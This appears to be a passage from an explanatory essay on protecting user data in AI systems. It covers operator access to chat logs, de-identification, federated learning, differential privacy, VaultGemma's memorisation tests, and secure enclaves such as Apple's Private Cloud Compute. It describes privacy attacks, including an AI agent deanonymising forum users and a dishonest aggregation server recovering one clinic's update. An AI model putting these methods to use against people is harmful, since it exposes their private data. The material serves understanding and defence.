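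Automatic checks inside the protected system are the best reply to this objection so far. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* explains that the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI does not. The customer can choose to share the content, for instance to show that its activity was legitimate. If a patient's message about an overdose triggered an alert, the clinic would get the details, and it is better placed to help her than a reviewer at OpenAI.

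OpenAI's version of the alert contains only a category and a severity, so it can reveal very little of the text. With 16 categories and four severity levels, for example, there would be only 64 possible alerts. Each would carry six bits of information, less than a typed character normally takes up. But whoever writes the rules decides what those bits mean. A rule that triggered whenever a message mentioned pregnancy would reveal something very sensitive with a single alert. The clinic would therefore want to inspect the rules, but if OpenAI published them, attackers could use them to avoid detection.

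The arrangement works less well when the customer is the attacker, because they would receive the full alert and have no reason to share the evidence. OpenAI could close accounts based on the category and severity alone, but it would sometimes close an innocent customer's account. Automatic checks may also miss new kinds of misuse that a person reading the requests would recognise.

In November 2025, while it was resisting the order to hand over chats, OpenAI announced similar long-term plans for consumers. It would encrypt ChatGPT messages so that even its own staff could not read them. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious cases, such as a threat to someone's life, might be escalated. For a person to review those cases, the system would need a way to decrypt chats, which a court or a new owner might also try to use.

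Automatic checks therefore reduce the conflict but don't remove it. A clinic's messages are mostly routine and come from known staff, so the operator probably loses little by not reading them. The case for readable logs is stronger when strangers have access to a model that can find security flaws.

### Requests to see or delete data

Suppose an operator replaces a patient's name with a random code and discards the list that connects the two. If the patient asks to see her data or have it deleted, the operator can't tell which records are hers, though someone who knows her might still recognise them from the other details.

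Veale and colleagues found this combination in systems run by large organisations. The data remained "clearly reidentifiable by a capable adversary", but the organisations had difficulty letting people see it, erase it or object to its use. Open Rights Group's *The right of access in GDPR* recounts one of the study's two cases, which concerned wifi data that Transport for London collected on the Underground. Veale and colleagues attribute the combination to practitioners having come to treat data protection by design mainly as a matter of confidentiality.

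The conflict mostly affects systems that keep only some data from the operator. An operator that never received the message has nothing to show or delete. One that has to store something could let the clinic keep the list of codes and pass on the patient's request with the right code attached. If the clinic also held the only key to the stored copy, it could destroy the key and make the copy unreadable even if the operator forgot to erase it, which Alexa users could not do.

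This solution moves the problem to whoever keeps the codes and keys. If a patient keeps her own code, she might lose it and be unable to ask for her records, or a thief might steal it and ask for them in her place.

### Confidential systems with harmful purposes

A system can keep every message secret and still treat people badly. A clinic could run a local model that predicts which patients will miss appointments and gives them the least convenient times. No outside company would see their data, but patients with sick children or unpredictable shifts would find it harder to see a doctor.

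In *Privacy and Data Protection by Design*, Pohle argues that engineers often redefine privacy in narrow technical terms without telling lawyers or the public. Research on anonymising statistics, for example, usually tries to protect against third parties, while data protection law also treats the organisation that holds the data as a possible attacker. He also criticises the belief that the law no longer applies once processing moves to the user's own device. The GDPR holds whoever determines the purposes and means of the processing responsible, and that may still be the company that wrote the software.

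Confidentiality can also give a system's owner more power. In the copyright cases, OpenAI offered to search the 20 million chats itself and hand over only those that involved the publishers' work, which would have exposed fewer users' chats. But Data Privacy and Security Insider points out that when one side controls the search, the other may be unable to check that the results are complete. If ChatGPT had kept no logs at all, the publishers would have had much less evidence of what it reproduced. A patient who suspected that an assistant gave worse answers to people like her would have the same difficulty finding evidence.

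The objection about harmful purposes doesn't favour promises over structure, because an operator with bad intentions could usually do more harm if it could read everything. Structure can also rule out some harmful purposes by denying a system the data it would need. The objection about lost evidence is harder to answer. Patients and clinics could keep their own copies of what an assistant told them to support a complaint, but the publishers needed to see strangers' chats.

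### When structure is worth its cost

The argument holds if its assumption about the drawbacks of protection is made explicit. Let *p* be the chance that data gets out under a promise alone, *q* the chance with a structural protection added, *H* the harm if it gets out, and *C* the total drawbacks of the protection. These drawbacks include worse drafts, undetected misuse and lost evidence as well as expense. The protection is worth having when (*p* − *q*) × *H* is greater than *C*. Nobody can give the clinic a reliable figure for *p*, but it is probably higher when the operator keeps data for years or could profit from training on it.

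By this standard, the clinic should remove the patient's name before it sends a request, since that takes almost no effort. It should also leave out any part of the chart that doesn't improve the draft. The medication list probably has to stay, which makes protecting the text itself more valuable. Running a model on the premises is a bigger decision, because the clinic would have to buy hardware and employ someone to maintain it. A psychiatric clinic that fears demands for its records might find this worthwhile, although a court could still order it to hand over its own copies. If a clinic uses its assistant only to reschedule appointments, a contract with a short retention period may be enough.

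Some commitments can only be promises. The doctor has to read the message, so the patient depends on the doctor's discretion and the clinic's rules. Encryption can't make the clinic correct a mistaken note about a pregnancy, or stop it from using what it learns for purposes other than her care. A structural protection also can't guarantee that the operator will still offer it next year. The clinic can ask the operator to commit to that in the contract and to give notice before any change. If the operator withdraws the protection early, the clinic can claim the cost of moving to another supplier under that contract.

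## Protecting people whose data trains a model

Suppose the clinic wants its assistant to write more like its own doctors. It could have an existing model fine-tuned, which means trained further on a smaller, specialised collection of text, in this case several years of patients' messages and doctors' replies. The finished model might repeat parts of those messages to anyone who uses it, so a promise to store them carefully would not be enough. The clinic can leave data out of the training set, keep it on its own machines during training, or limit how much any one message can change the model.

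### Leaving data out

A model can't memorise a message that isn't in its training data. Data minimisation therefore starts with asking what the model needs to learn. For example, a model meant to imitate doctors' tone may need only a few thousand of their good replies, with no billing queries or test results. Filters can then delete phone numbers, email addresses and other recognisable patterns from those replies.

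A model is much more likely to memorise text that is repeated in its training data. On a patient portal, each reply may quote the whole conversation, so a sentence about a patient's tablets could easily appear ten times. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generated large amounts of text from several models and looked for passages copied from the training data. A passage that occurred ten times in the training data was generated about 1,000 times more often than one that occurred once. Deduplication, which removes the repeats, cut the amount of copied text by a factor of about 20. The original datasets contained millions of repeated passages even though their makers had already removed duplicate documents, so the clinic would have to look for repeated passages as well as duplicate documents.

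The number of times personal data must appear in training before a model is likely to reproduce it depends on the model. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) inserted email addresses and phone numbers between one and 50 times each into the fine-tuning data of four small models. They then gave each model the words just before an address or number and checked whether the model reproduced it. Gemma-2-2B reproduced 47% of those that appeared five times and 88% of those that appeared ten times. Gemma-3-1B reproduced almost none of those that appeared ten times, but 62% of those that appeared 50 times.

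Deduplication leaves one copy of everything, including bank passwords and medical records. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) warns that deduplication is not enough for such data, which nobody should use for training. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) that removing some personal information from the training data can cause a model to memorise other personal information. If the clinic deleted one patient's messages at her request and retrained the model, it would need to test the new model for leaks about everyone else.

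### Why removing names is not enough

The clinic could instead keep the messages and remove the names. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, lists identifiers that an organisation can strip from records under its Safe Harbor method, but software has to find them first. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a case in which a name-finding model trained on one collection of clinical notes found only 39% of the names in another hospital's nursing notes. Dictionary lookup tools found 97%. Even at 97%, 300 names would remain in a set of messages that originally contained 10,000.

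The remaining text can also identify people. *Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that Safe Harbor suits tables of categories but ignores how the other details in a clinical note correlate with a patient's identity. A message that mentions a rare disease, a twin pregnancy and a job at the local fire station may identify someone even without a name.

AI has made this kind of identification cheap. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, handles and direct links, and asked an AI agent to find the person on the web. The agent correctly identified 67% of them, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues point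 out that people who link to their own profiles are easier to find than most. Patients' messages also have fewer public traces to match, but a patient's employer or former husband may already know enough to recognise her.

### Federated learning and secure aggregation

Federated learning lets several organisations, or millions of phones, train a shared model without pooling their data. Suppose three clinics take part. A central server sends each clinic the current model. Each clinic trains it on its own messages and sends back an update, which is a list of changes to the model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers). The server averages the updates, applies the result to the model and sends out the new version for another round.

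The messages stay in the clinics, but an update can reveal what was in them. Training relies on gradients, which give the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's error. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) expresses the gradient for one layer of the model as that layer's input multiplied by an error signal. For a single message, the gradient therefore consists of scaled copies of the input, which encodes the patient's words. Averaging over many messages mixes the copies together, but an update based on only a few may still reveal a lot.

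Secure aggregation hides each clinic's update from the server and reveals only the total. Each pair of clinics agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one clinic adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. *LightSecAgg* (2021) explains the method with three participants, and the table also uses three, with invented updates of 4, 7 and 2. The arithmetic wraps around at 100, as a clock's does at 12, so −124 becomes 76.

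| Clinic | Update | Mask shared with A | Mask shared with B | Mask shared with C | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | – | +30 | +45 | 79 |
| B | 7 | −30 | – | +81 | 58 |
| C | 2 | −45 | −81 | – | 76 |

The server adds 79, 58 and 76 to get 213, which wraps round to 13. This is the correct total of 4, 7 and 2 because each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel. The server can't learn anything about clinic B from the 58 alone, since any other update could also have become 58 with a different mask. A real update contains millions of numbers or more, and *DisAgg* (2026) describes how each pair of devices expands a short shared secret into a mask as long as the update.

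If clinic C loses its connection before it sends anything, the masks it shares with the other clinics stay in their numbers and spoil the total. The clinics therefore give each other pieces of their secrets in advance, so that the remaining ones can help the server reconstruct C's masks. A dishonest server could exploit this by receiving C's masked number, 76, claiming that C had dropped out, collecting C's masks and working out the original number, 2. *Turbo-Aggregate* (2020) explains that each participant adds a second, private mask to prevent this. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes how, for any one clinic, the others release either the pieces of its shared masks or the pieces of its private mask. The server would need both to see the update. According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), the original protocol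 still works if up to a third of the devices drop out, and stays secure against an attacker who controls up to a third of the devices and can see everything that happens on the server.

A dishonest server has other ways to learn something about an individual clinic's messages, even when the masks work perfectly, because it controls what goes into the sum. If it secretly runs clinics B and C, it can subtract their updates, 7 and 2, from the total of 13 to get A's. It can also tamper with the model it sends out. It might give B and C a version designed to produce updates of zero, leaving only A's update in the total, or send everyone a model with a layer that copies some of the text into the update. The clinics could compare the versions they received, but recognising a maliciously designed layer takes more expertise than most clinics have.

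Secure aggregation also does not reduce memorisation, since the server gets the exact total and the finished model can still repeat a patient's message. The clinics can reduce both risks by adding random noise to their updates before masking them. Differential privacy is a way to measure how much protection a given amount of noise provides.

### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output of a computation. In 2023 Naomi Lefkovitz, who manages privacy engineering at NIST, called it the best known protection against attacks on a model after training, but added that it won't prevent every type of attack.

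A simple example of differential privacy, adapted from Ted's *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, is a survey about medication. A clinic wants to know how many patients skip their medication, but patients may not want to admit it. Each patient secretly flips a coin. On heads, she answers truthfully. On tails, she flips again and says yes for heads and no for tails. A patient who skips her medication says yes 75% of the time, and one who doesn't says yes 25% of the time, so a yes proves little about any one patient. The clinic can still estimate the overall rate. If 400 of 1,000 patients say yes, about 250 of those answers come from the second coin. That leaves about 150 yeses among the roughly 500 truthful answers, so about 30% of patients skip their medication.

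The general definition covers any computation M that involves some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Pr means "the probability that", and *e* is a constant of about 2.718. In words, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. In the survey, the probability of a yes differs by a factor of three, so ε is about 1.1 and δ is zero. In model training, M is the whole training process and its output is the finished model.

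The allowance δ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data. With δ = 1/10,000, a clinic with 10,000 patients could satisfy the definition, even at ε = 0, by picking one patient at random and publishing her entire record.

To see what ε means for a patient, imagine an attacker who wants to know whether her record was in the training data. He knows every other record and considers the odds even. With δ taken as zero, examining the model can multiply his odds by at most e^ε, so his certainty can't exceed e^ε / (1 + e^ε):

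- At ε = 0.5, he can reach at most about 62%.
- At ε = 2, he can reach at most about 88%.
- At ε = 8, he can reach at most about 99.97%.

An attacker who starts with a weaker suspicion has a lower maximum, but a large ε can still let that suspicion grow substantially. Ted calculates that at ε = 5, a suspicion of 10% could rise to 94%. These maximums hold whatever method the attacker uses, and real attacks may fall far short of them. In *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) expressed the guarantee as a limit on what such an attacker could infer, whatever else he knows, and showed that a version of it also holds when δ is above zero.

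Privacy loss adds up across separate releases. If the clinic publishes a new model every month, each trained on the same messages with ε = 2, the simple rule of adding the values gives a total of ε = 8 after four months. The attacker's maximum chance of guessing correctly rises from 88% to 99.97%, even though each model on its own meets the stricter standard of ε = 2.

### Training with DP-SGD

Engineers usually train models by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They take a random batch of examples, compute the average gradient, adjust the model slightly and repeat. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) sets out a private version, DP-SGD, which changes each round as follows:

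1. Compute a separate gradient for every example in the batch.
2. Shrink any gradient longer than a fixed limit *C* until its length is *C*. This is called clipping.
3. Add the clipped gradients together, add random noise in proportion to *C*, divide by the batch size and adjust the model.
4. Record the privacy cost of the round. A procedure called an accountant keeps the running total, from which it calculates the final ε.

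The noisy gradient is (1/*B*) × (Σ *c*ᵢ*g*ᵢ + σ*C* × *N*), where *B* is the batch size, *g*ᵢ is the gradient of example *i*, *c*ᵢ is the factor that shrinks that gradient, σ sets the amount of noise, and *N* is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve.

Suppose *C* is 1 and an unusual message about a patient's rare disease produces a gradient of length 20. Clipping shortens the gradient to length 1, so the message can shift the total by at most 1 in any direction. If the noise in that direction is typically around 0.6, an observer can't easily tell whether the message was there. But if 10,000 messages all push the model toward beginning a reply politely, together they can shift the total by up to 10,000, and the noise makes hardly any difference.

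Clipping alone does not prevent a model from leaking its training data. When Noor and colleagues used clipping without noise on LLaMA-3.2-1B, it delayed the leaks, but the model still output every address and number that had appeared 50 times in that data.

The noise is harder to manage in large models. DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter, so the total grows with the number of parameters, while the clipped gradients stay the same length. Wang and colleagues call it inevitable that the noise outweighs the signal in large models, though such models can still learn something useful. Large batches help because they spread the same noise over more examples. *JAX-Privacy* (2026) reports that Google has used this method to fine-tune models with several billion parameters on thousands of machines. It also warns that the components must fit together closely, which makes a correct implementation hard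 to write and audit. A stated ε is therefore worth checking, and NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) explains how.

### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters trained from the start with DP-SGD. *VaultGemma* (2025), the technical report, describes it as the largest openly available model of its kind. The report gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words). Each round of training used about 518,000 sequences.

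Google tested VaultGemma for memorisation with about a million samples from its training data. It gave the model the first 50 tokens of each sample and compared the model's next 50 tokens with the original. None of the outputs matched, even when Google counted near-copies that differed by up to 10%. Every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had reproduced some training data.

The protection came with a large loss of accuracy. The table compares the model's scores on three standard tests with those of Gemma 3, a newer Google model of the same size, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

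| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a description continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Privacy probably does not explain all of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's data and older training recipe. *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) also reports that the noise added for privacy makes training less stable and requires larger batches and more computation.

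VaultGemma's guarantee covers only the data Google trained it on. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned it without differential privacy, it reproduced 46% of the addresses and numbers that had appeared 50 times in the fine-tuning data. Conversely, a clinic that fine-tunes an ordinary model with DP-SGD protects its patients, but not the people whose data the model had already memorised.

### Privately trained models in 2026

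Noor and colleagues also fine-tuned all four of their models with DP-SGD at ε = 5. They recovered none of the addresses and numbers in 9,600 attempts, and none when they allowed ten tries for each. Smaller checks at ε = 3 and ε = 8 gave the same result. The theoretical limit on an attacker's success is much higher at ε = 8 than at ε = 3, so these attacks were evidently far from the worst case. The models were also small, with one to two billion parameters, and a more determined attacker might do better.

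The loss of accuracy varied. In one test, models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would score about 33%. With DP-SGD, Gemma-2-2B fell from 87% to 74%, LLaMA-3.2-1B from 79% to 47%, and VaultGemma from 54% to 32%. A model that has learned so little from its training data has less to leak, which may account for some of the protection.

For a clinic, false statements may be a more serious problem than low test scores. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write encyclopaedia articles and used another model to check each claim. On scientific topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although it was released before any of the reference articles existed. Human checkers also found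 more unsupported claims in the output of a privately fine-tuned version of another model than in that of an ordinarily fine-tuned version.

Ramesh and colleagues had expected private training to make models miss rare facts, but the models replaced them with false ones. In another experiment, they trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, over 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, the model learned a fact only if it appeared 60 times in each pass. At ε = 13 and below, it learned none of them, even at that frequency. The experiment was small, but the problem is built into the method. If a rare drug interaction and a patient's secret each appear in only one message, DP-SGD can't distinguish them, so it suppresses both. The clinic would do better to use such a model for tone and look up medical facts elsewhere.

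### Protecting a sequence or protecting a person

Every differential privacy guarantee has a unit, the piece of data that differs between the two datasets it compares. VaultGemma's unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. If a patient appears in only one sequence, her guarantee is ε = 2. If she appears in four, the guarantee for all her data weakens to ε = 8, and the attacker's maximum accuracy rises from 88% to 99.97%. A patient with a chronic illness might write to her clinic 50 times, which would give ε = 100 and no meaningful guarantee.

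Repeated text weakens the guarantee in the same way. Google's sampling could put one document into VaultGemma's training data up to seven times, and according to the technical report, each copy counts as a separate unit under the guarantee. Google chose the million samples in its memorisation test at random, so most had probably not appeared often.

*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) retested VaultGemma on about 14,500 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly on the first attempt, and 9.8% when it had five attempts. On the first attempt, Gemma-2-2B, which has about twice as many parameters, completed 10.9%, and LLaMA-3.2-1B, which is about VaultGemma's size, completed 10.7%. The repeat counts come from the Pile, not VaultGemma's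 training data, so nobody outside Google knows how often the model was trained on each passage. The result is consistent with Google's guarantee, which offers little protection for text that occurs many times, but it means that "no memorization detected" applies to a much narrower case than a reader might assume.

The clinic can choose a unit of privacy that covers a whole patient. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to producing synthetic data with differential privacy, describes two ways to do this. The clinic could keep only one document from each patient, which leaves less data to learn from, or keep several and account for them together, which requires more noise for the same ε. The guide also notes that most papers on private synthetic text don't discuss their unit, in which case it is probably a single example.

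Even protection for each user has limits, because people write about one another. If the clinic treats only the messages a patient wrote as her data, her diagnosis may still appear in her husband's messages and in her doctor's notes to a colleague. The clinic could group everything that mentions her into one unit, but it would first have to find every mention, which is as hard as removing names.

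### Deductions and later messages

Differential privacy allows a model to learn anything that is true of patients in general, such as the link between folic acid, morning sickness and pregnancy. Removing one woman's messages would hardly change that pattern, so the model can apply it to her even if her messages were never in the training data. *Context-Aware Classification and Grading of Sensitive Information in Online Conversational Health Data* (2026) cites earlier research that counts such inferences as privacy violations in their own right. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) warns that someone might use a differential privacy guarantee to justify deploying a model without further review.

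The measures also protect only the data used in training. Training the model with ε = 0.5 would not stop the operator from reading a message that a patient sends next week.

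## Running a model without letting the operator read the request

An ordinary model needs the patient's message in readable form, so whoever controls the computer that runs the model can usually read the message. There are three ways to avoid this. The patient or the clinic can run the model on their own device. The operator can run it in a secure enclave, a hardware-protected area of a server whose contents the server's owner should not be able to read. Or the patient's device can encrypt the message in a way that lets the operator compute on it without decrypting it.

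### On the user's own device

If the patient's phone runs the model, no operator receives her request. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a technical description of its cloud system for AI, explains why Apple considers this the safest arrangement. Users control their own devices, researchers can inspect the hardware and software, and Apple keeps no special access. An attacker also has no central store of requests to break into.

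The model has to fit in the device's memory, however. Qwen3-235B, which the Brussels hospital ran on its premises, has 235 billion parameters. Even with each parameter compressed to four bits, it needs about 118 gigabytes, far more memory than a phone has. A model with 3 billion parameters would need only 1.5 gigabytes at the same compression.

Apple's newest models range from ones that run on the device to ones that need a data centre, according to its June 2026 post *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. *PCC* (2024), an analysis by the security firm Trail of Bits, considered large language models impractical on battery-powered devices, which now looks too sweeping. Apple still sends the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning, to the cloud. A small model could probably summarise a message about nausea and an appointment, but the clinic might not trust it to notice a dangerous combination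 of drugs.

### On encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. A toy version of RSA, an encryption method from the 1970s, shows how this is possible. To encrypt a number, the patient's device raises it to the power of 3, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. This turns 2 into 8, and 4 into 31. The operator sees only 8 and 31. It multiplies them, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 17. To decrypt the answer, the device raises 17 to the power of 7, its secret number, and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. The result is 8, which is 2 × 4. The operator has done the multiplication without decrypting either number. (With numbers this small it could easily guess them, so real schemes use much larger ones and add randomness.)

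Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A language model consists mostly of additions and multiplications, so an operator could in principle run all of it on encrypted text. Engineers have to approximate the other steps, such as turning scores into probabilities, using those two operations. Each encrypted number also contains some random noise, which grows with every multiplication. The computer has to keep reducing the noise before it corrupts the result, and this takes a great deal of extra computation.

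*OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open design for secure enclaves, gives a speed of about 0.2 tokens per second for THOR, a homomorphic system from 2025. At that speed, a reply of about 100 words (130 tokens) would take nearly 11 minutes. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), consultants at the security firm NCC Group, judge that the best methods are still "many orders of magnitude" too inefficient for running AI models. Google hired NCC Group to review its own enclave system.

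They reach the same conclusion about splitting the computation among several companies so that none of them can read the message unless enough collude. They write that, for now, any practical system has to process readable text and that users have to trust whoever made the hardware.

### In a secure enclave

In most current designs, the enclave is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a shared server. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that never leave the chip, so an administrator who copies the memory can't read it. AI models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), and recent Nvidia GPUs have a similar confidential mode. The main processor and the GPU also encrypt the data they send each other. Before the patient's phone sends anything, it can use remote attestation, a statement signed by the chip, to check which software the enclave is running.

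This approach requires much less computation than homomorphic encryption because the model works on unencrypted text. *OpenPcc* tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model on an Nvidia H100 GPU and an Intel processor. The security steps added a single-digit percentage to the GPU's processing time per request. Checking the attestation added a few milliseconds per request when the system reused recent results. These figures exclude any slowdown from the protected hardware itself.

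| Design | Who can read the patient's message | Cost | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's own device | Whoever controls the device | Memory, battery life and often weaker answers | Whatever fits in the device's memory |
| Secure enclave | Only the software inside, unless someone defeats the hardware or changes the software | A few per cent more time in *OpenPcc*'s test, plus the cost of the protected hardware | Very large models, including Google's Gemini |
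| Homomorphic encryption | Only the holder of the key | Nearly 11 minutes for a short reply at THOR's speed | Too slow for the models that chat services use |

### One request through Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that its phones, tablets and computers can't handle themselves. Suppose the patient asks her iPhone to shorten her message before she sends it to the clinic, and the task needs a larger model. The request then goes through these steps:

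1. The phone puts together a request containing her text, the model it needs and some settings.
2. It asks a load balancer, a machine that distributes work among servers, which servers are likely to be free. The load balancer suggests a few without knowing who is asking.
3. The phone checks each server's certificate and software, and encrypts the request so that only the servers that pass can read it.
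4. It attaches a single-use credential, which shows that the request comes from a legitimate user. Apple signs these credentials without seeing their contents, so it can't tell later whose credential it is looking at.
5. The phone sends everything through a relay that another company runs. The relay sees the phone's internet address but can't read the request. Apple receives the request without the address.
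6. One of the chosen servers decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the shortened message.
7. The server deletes her data.

The patient then sends the shortened message to the clinic, whose software passes it to the operator of the clinic's assistant. Private Cloud Compute can keep her draft from Apple, but it doesn't limit what that operator can read.

### Apple's requirements

Apple's first requirement is that servers use a request only to answer it and keep nothing afterwards, even for debugging. Because deletion by software can fail, each server also encrypts its data disk with a random key, which it replaces at every restart and never saves. Anything a bug leaves on the disk becomes unreadable when the server restarts. A security processor that Apple calls the Secure Enclave manages these keys. In this field, "secure enclave" usually means something broader, of which this processor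 is only one part.

A server that stores no user data can't use earlier conversations to answer a new request. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) cites ChatGPT's long-term memory as an example of a feature that requires the operator to have access to user data. In a system like Apple's, the phone could store earlier exchanges and resend them with each request, which would make the requests longer.

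The second requirement is that technology must enforce the guarantees. In many cloud services, the load balancer decrypts incoming traffic, so an engineer who turns on detailed logging to find a fault might record thousands of requests. Apple's load balancers don't have the keys to decrypt requests. The servers run only code that Apple has signed and approved for them, and nobody can add other code while they are running.

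The third requirement rules out privileged access for staff. During an outage, an engineer at an ordinary cloud company can often log in to a server with extensive permissions and may copy users' data while making a backup. Criminals try to steal those permissions to get the data. Apple left remote login and debugging tools out of its servers, so staff can't use them even in an emergency. Engineers receive only the kinds of measurements and log entries that Apple specified in advance. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* identifies the program that filters the logs before they leave a server.

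Apple's fourth requirement, non-targetability, is that nobody should be able to steer a particular user's requests to a chosen machine. Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access might break into a server. To make this harder, it takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing each server, fits a switch that detects tampering, and has an outside observer monitor the later checks. It also limits what an attacker could gain from one server.

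Suppose Apple has 10,000 servers and each phone encrypts its request for ten of them. An attacker who controls one server could decrypt about one request in 1,000, but couldn't make sure the patient's were among them. To use her internet address to direct her requests to that server, the attacker would also need to control both the load balancer and the relay. Apple can't hide what she writes about herself, so if she signs her message and it reaches the attacker's server, the attacker will know whose it is.

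The fifth requirement is verifiable transparency. Apple has also commissioned an audit of the system from the accounting firm EY (2026).

### The move to Google's cloud

Until 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's own chips in its own data centres. On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that it was extending the system to Google Cloud. It had worked with Google on new models for Apple Intelligence, which includes Siri, using the technology behind Google's Gemini models. The most demanding tasks, including those in which a model uses tools, now run on Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centres. InfoQ (2026) reports that Apple still uses its own servers too, and that it has not disclosed which Google Cloud regions it uses. A user worried about a particular country's courts therefore can't tell whether her request might be processed there.

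Apple says its five requirements have not changed, but the hardware is quite different. Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs provide the encrypted memory, and the design also uses Google's Titan security chip. In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write that Apple and Google built the serving platform together. Apple keeps control of the software because its devices accept only versions it has approved.

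For a request that goes to Google's cloud, the user has to trust these companies:

- Apple, to approve only software that protects her data.
- Google, to protect the machines in its data centres and make a sound security chip.
- Intel and Nvidia, to make chips that keep memory private and report truthfully on what they are running.
- The company that runs the relay, to keep users' addresses from the others.

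On Apple's own hardware, the list is just Apple and the relay company, but a longer list is not necessarily worse. *OpenPcc* criticises the original design because Apple both runs the service and makes the chips used to verify it. In Google's cloud, other manufacturers also make these chips. Apple also requires evidence from at least two independent manufacturers for any component that could leak users' data if someone compromised it. An attacker would probably have to defeat both to pass off a fake server as genuine. But a flaw that leaked data from a genuine GPU could still expose a request by itself, so the additional evidence helps more against fake servers than against this kind of flaw.

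Apple also keeps a tamper-evident record of all the Google hardware in the system. In June it said the Google version would gradually reach its full protections during a summer preview, so the earliest requests may have had less protection than later ones. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features* (2026), some features ask for permission before sending data to Google Cloud. This lets users decide whether to involve Google, although few are likely to know how the two versions differ.

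### Google's and Meta's systems

Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says the system runs the latest Gemini models for tasks too demanding for a phone. Ordinary AMD processors provide enclaves for most of the servers. The models run on Google's own AI chips, TPUs, which it has hardened to offer protection "comparable to a typical TEE" (a secure enclave). Google also checks for forbidden or copyrighted output inside enclaves, so staff do not have to see the reply to check it.

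Meta described Private Processing for WhatsApp in April 2025. Summarising WhatsApp messages with a normal cloud model would undo their end-to-end encryption, so Meta (2025) set out to run the model in enclaves. CyberInsider reports that these use AMD and Nvidia hardware. A request to summarise unread messages includes only the messages the user selects. Those may be other people's messages, so WhatsApp also has a setting that stops participants in a chat from using its messages for some AI features.

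In May 2026 Meta used the same system for Incognito Chat, which lets people talk to its AI assistant without Meta reading the conversation. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) reports that closing the app or locking the phone ends the session and erases its context. It adds that Meta did not separately say in its announcement whether it trains models on these chats. If the system works as Meta describes, Meta should have no stored chats to train on.

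All three companies say staff can't log in to the protected servers, and all three send requests through relays that other companies run. The table compares the remaining points.

| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main hardware | Apple's chips, or Intel, Nvidia and Google chips in Google's cloud | AMD processors and Google's TPUs | AMD and Nvidia chips |
| When the data goes | After the reply | At the end of the session | At the end of the session |
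| What lets a user in without naming her | Single-use credential | Anonymous token | Anonymous credential |
| Typical use | Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for the device | AI features on Pixel phones | WhatsApp summaries, writing help and Incognito Chat |

None of this fully protects users from the operator. Anderson and colleagues conclude that a rogue administrator at Google should not be able to obtain users' data, but that Google "as a whole organization" could. Servers in the system trust one another because Borg Prime, the program that assigns work across Google's network, has checked them and issued tokens to confirm it. Google could make Borg Prime issue a false token to a server altered to copy users' messages elsewhere. The consultants consider this power unavoidable because Google builds the chips that process the data.

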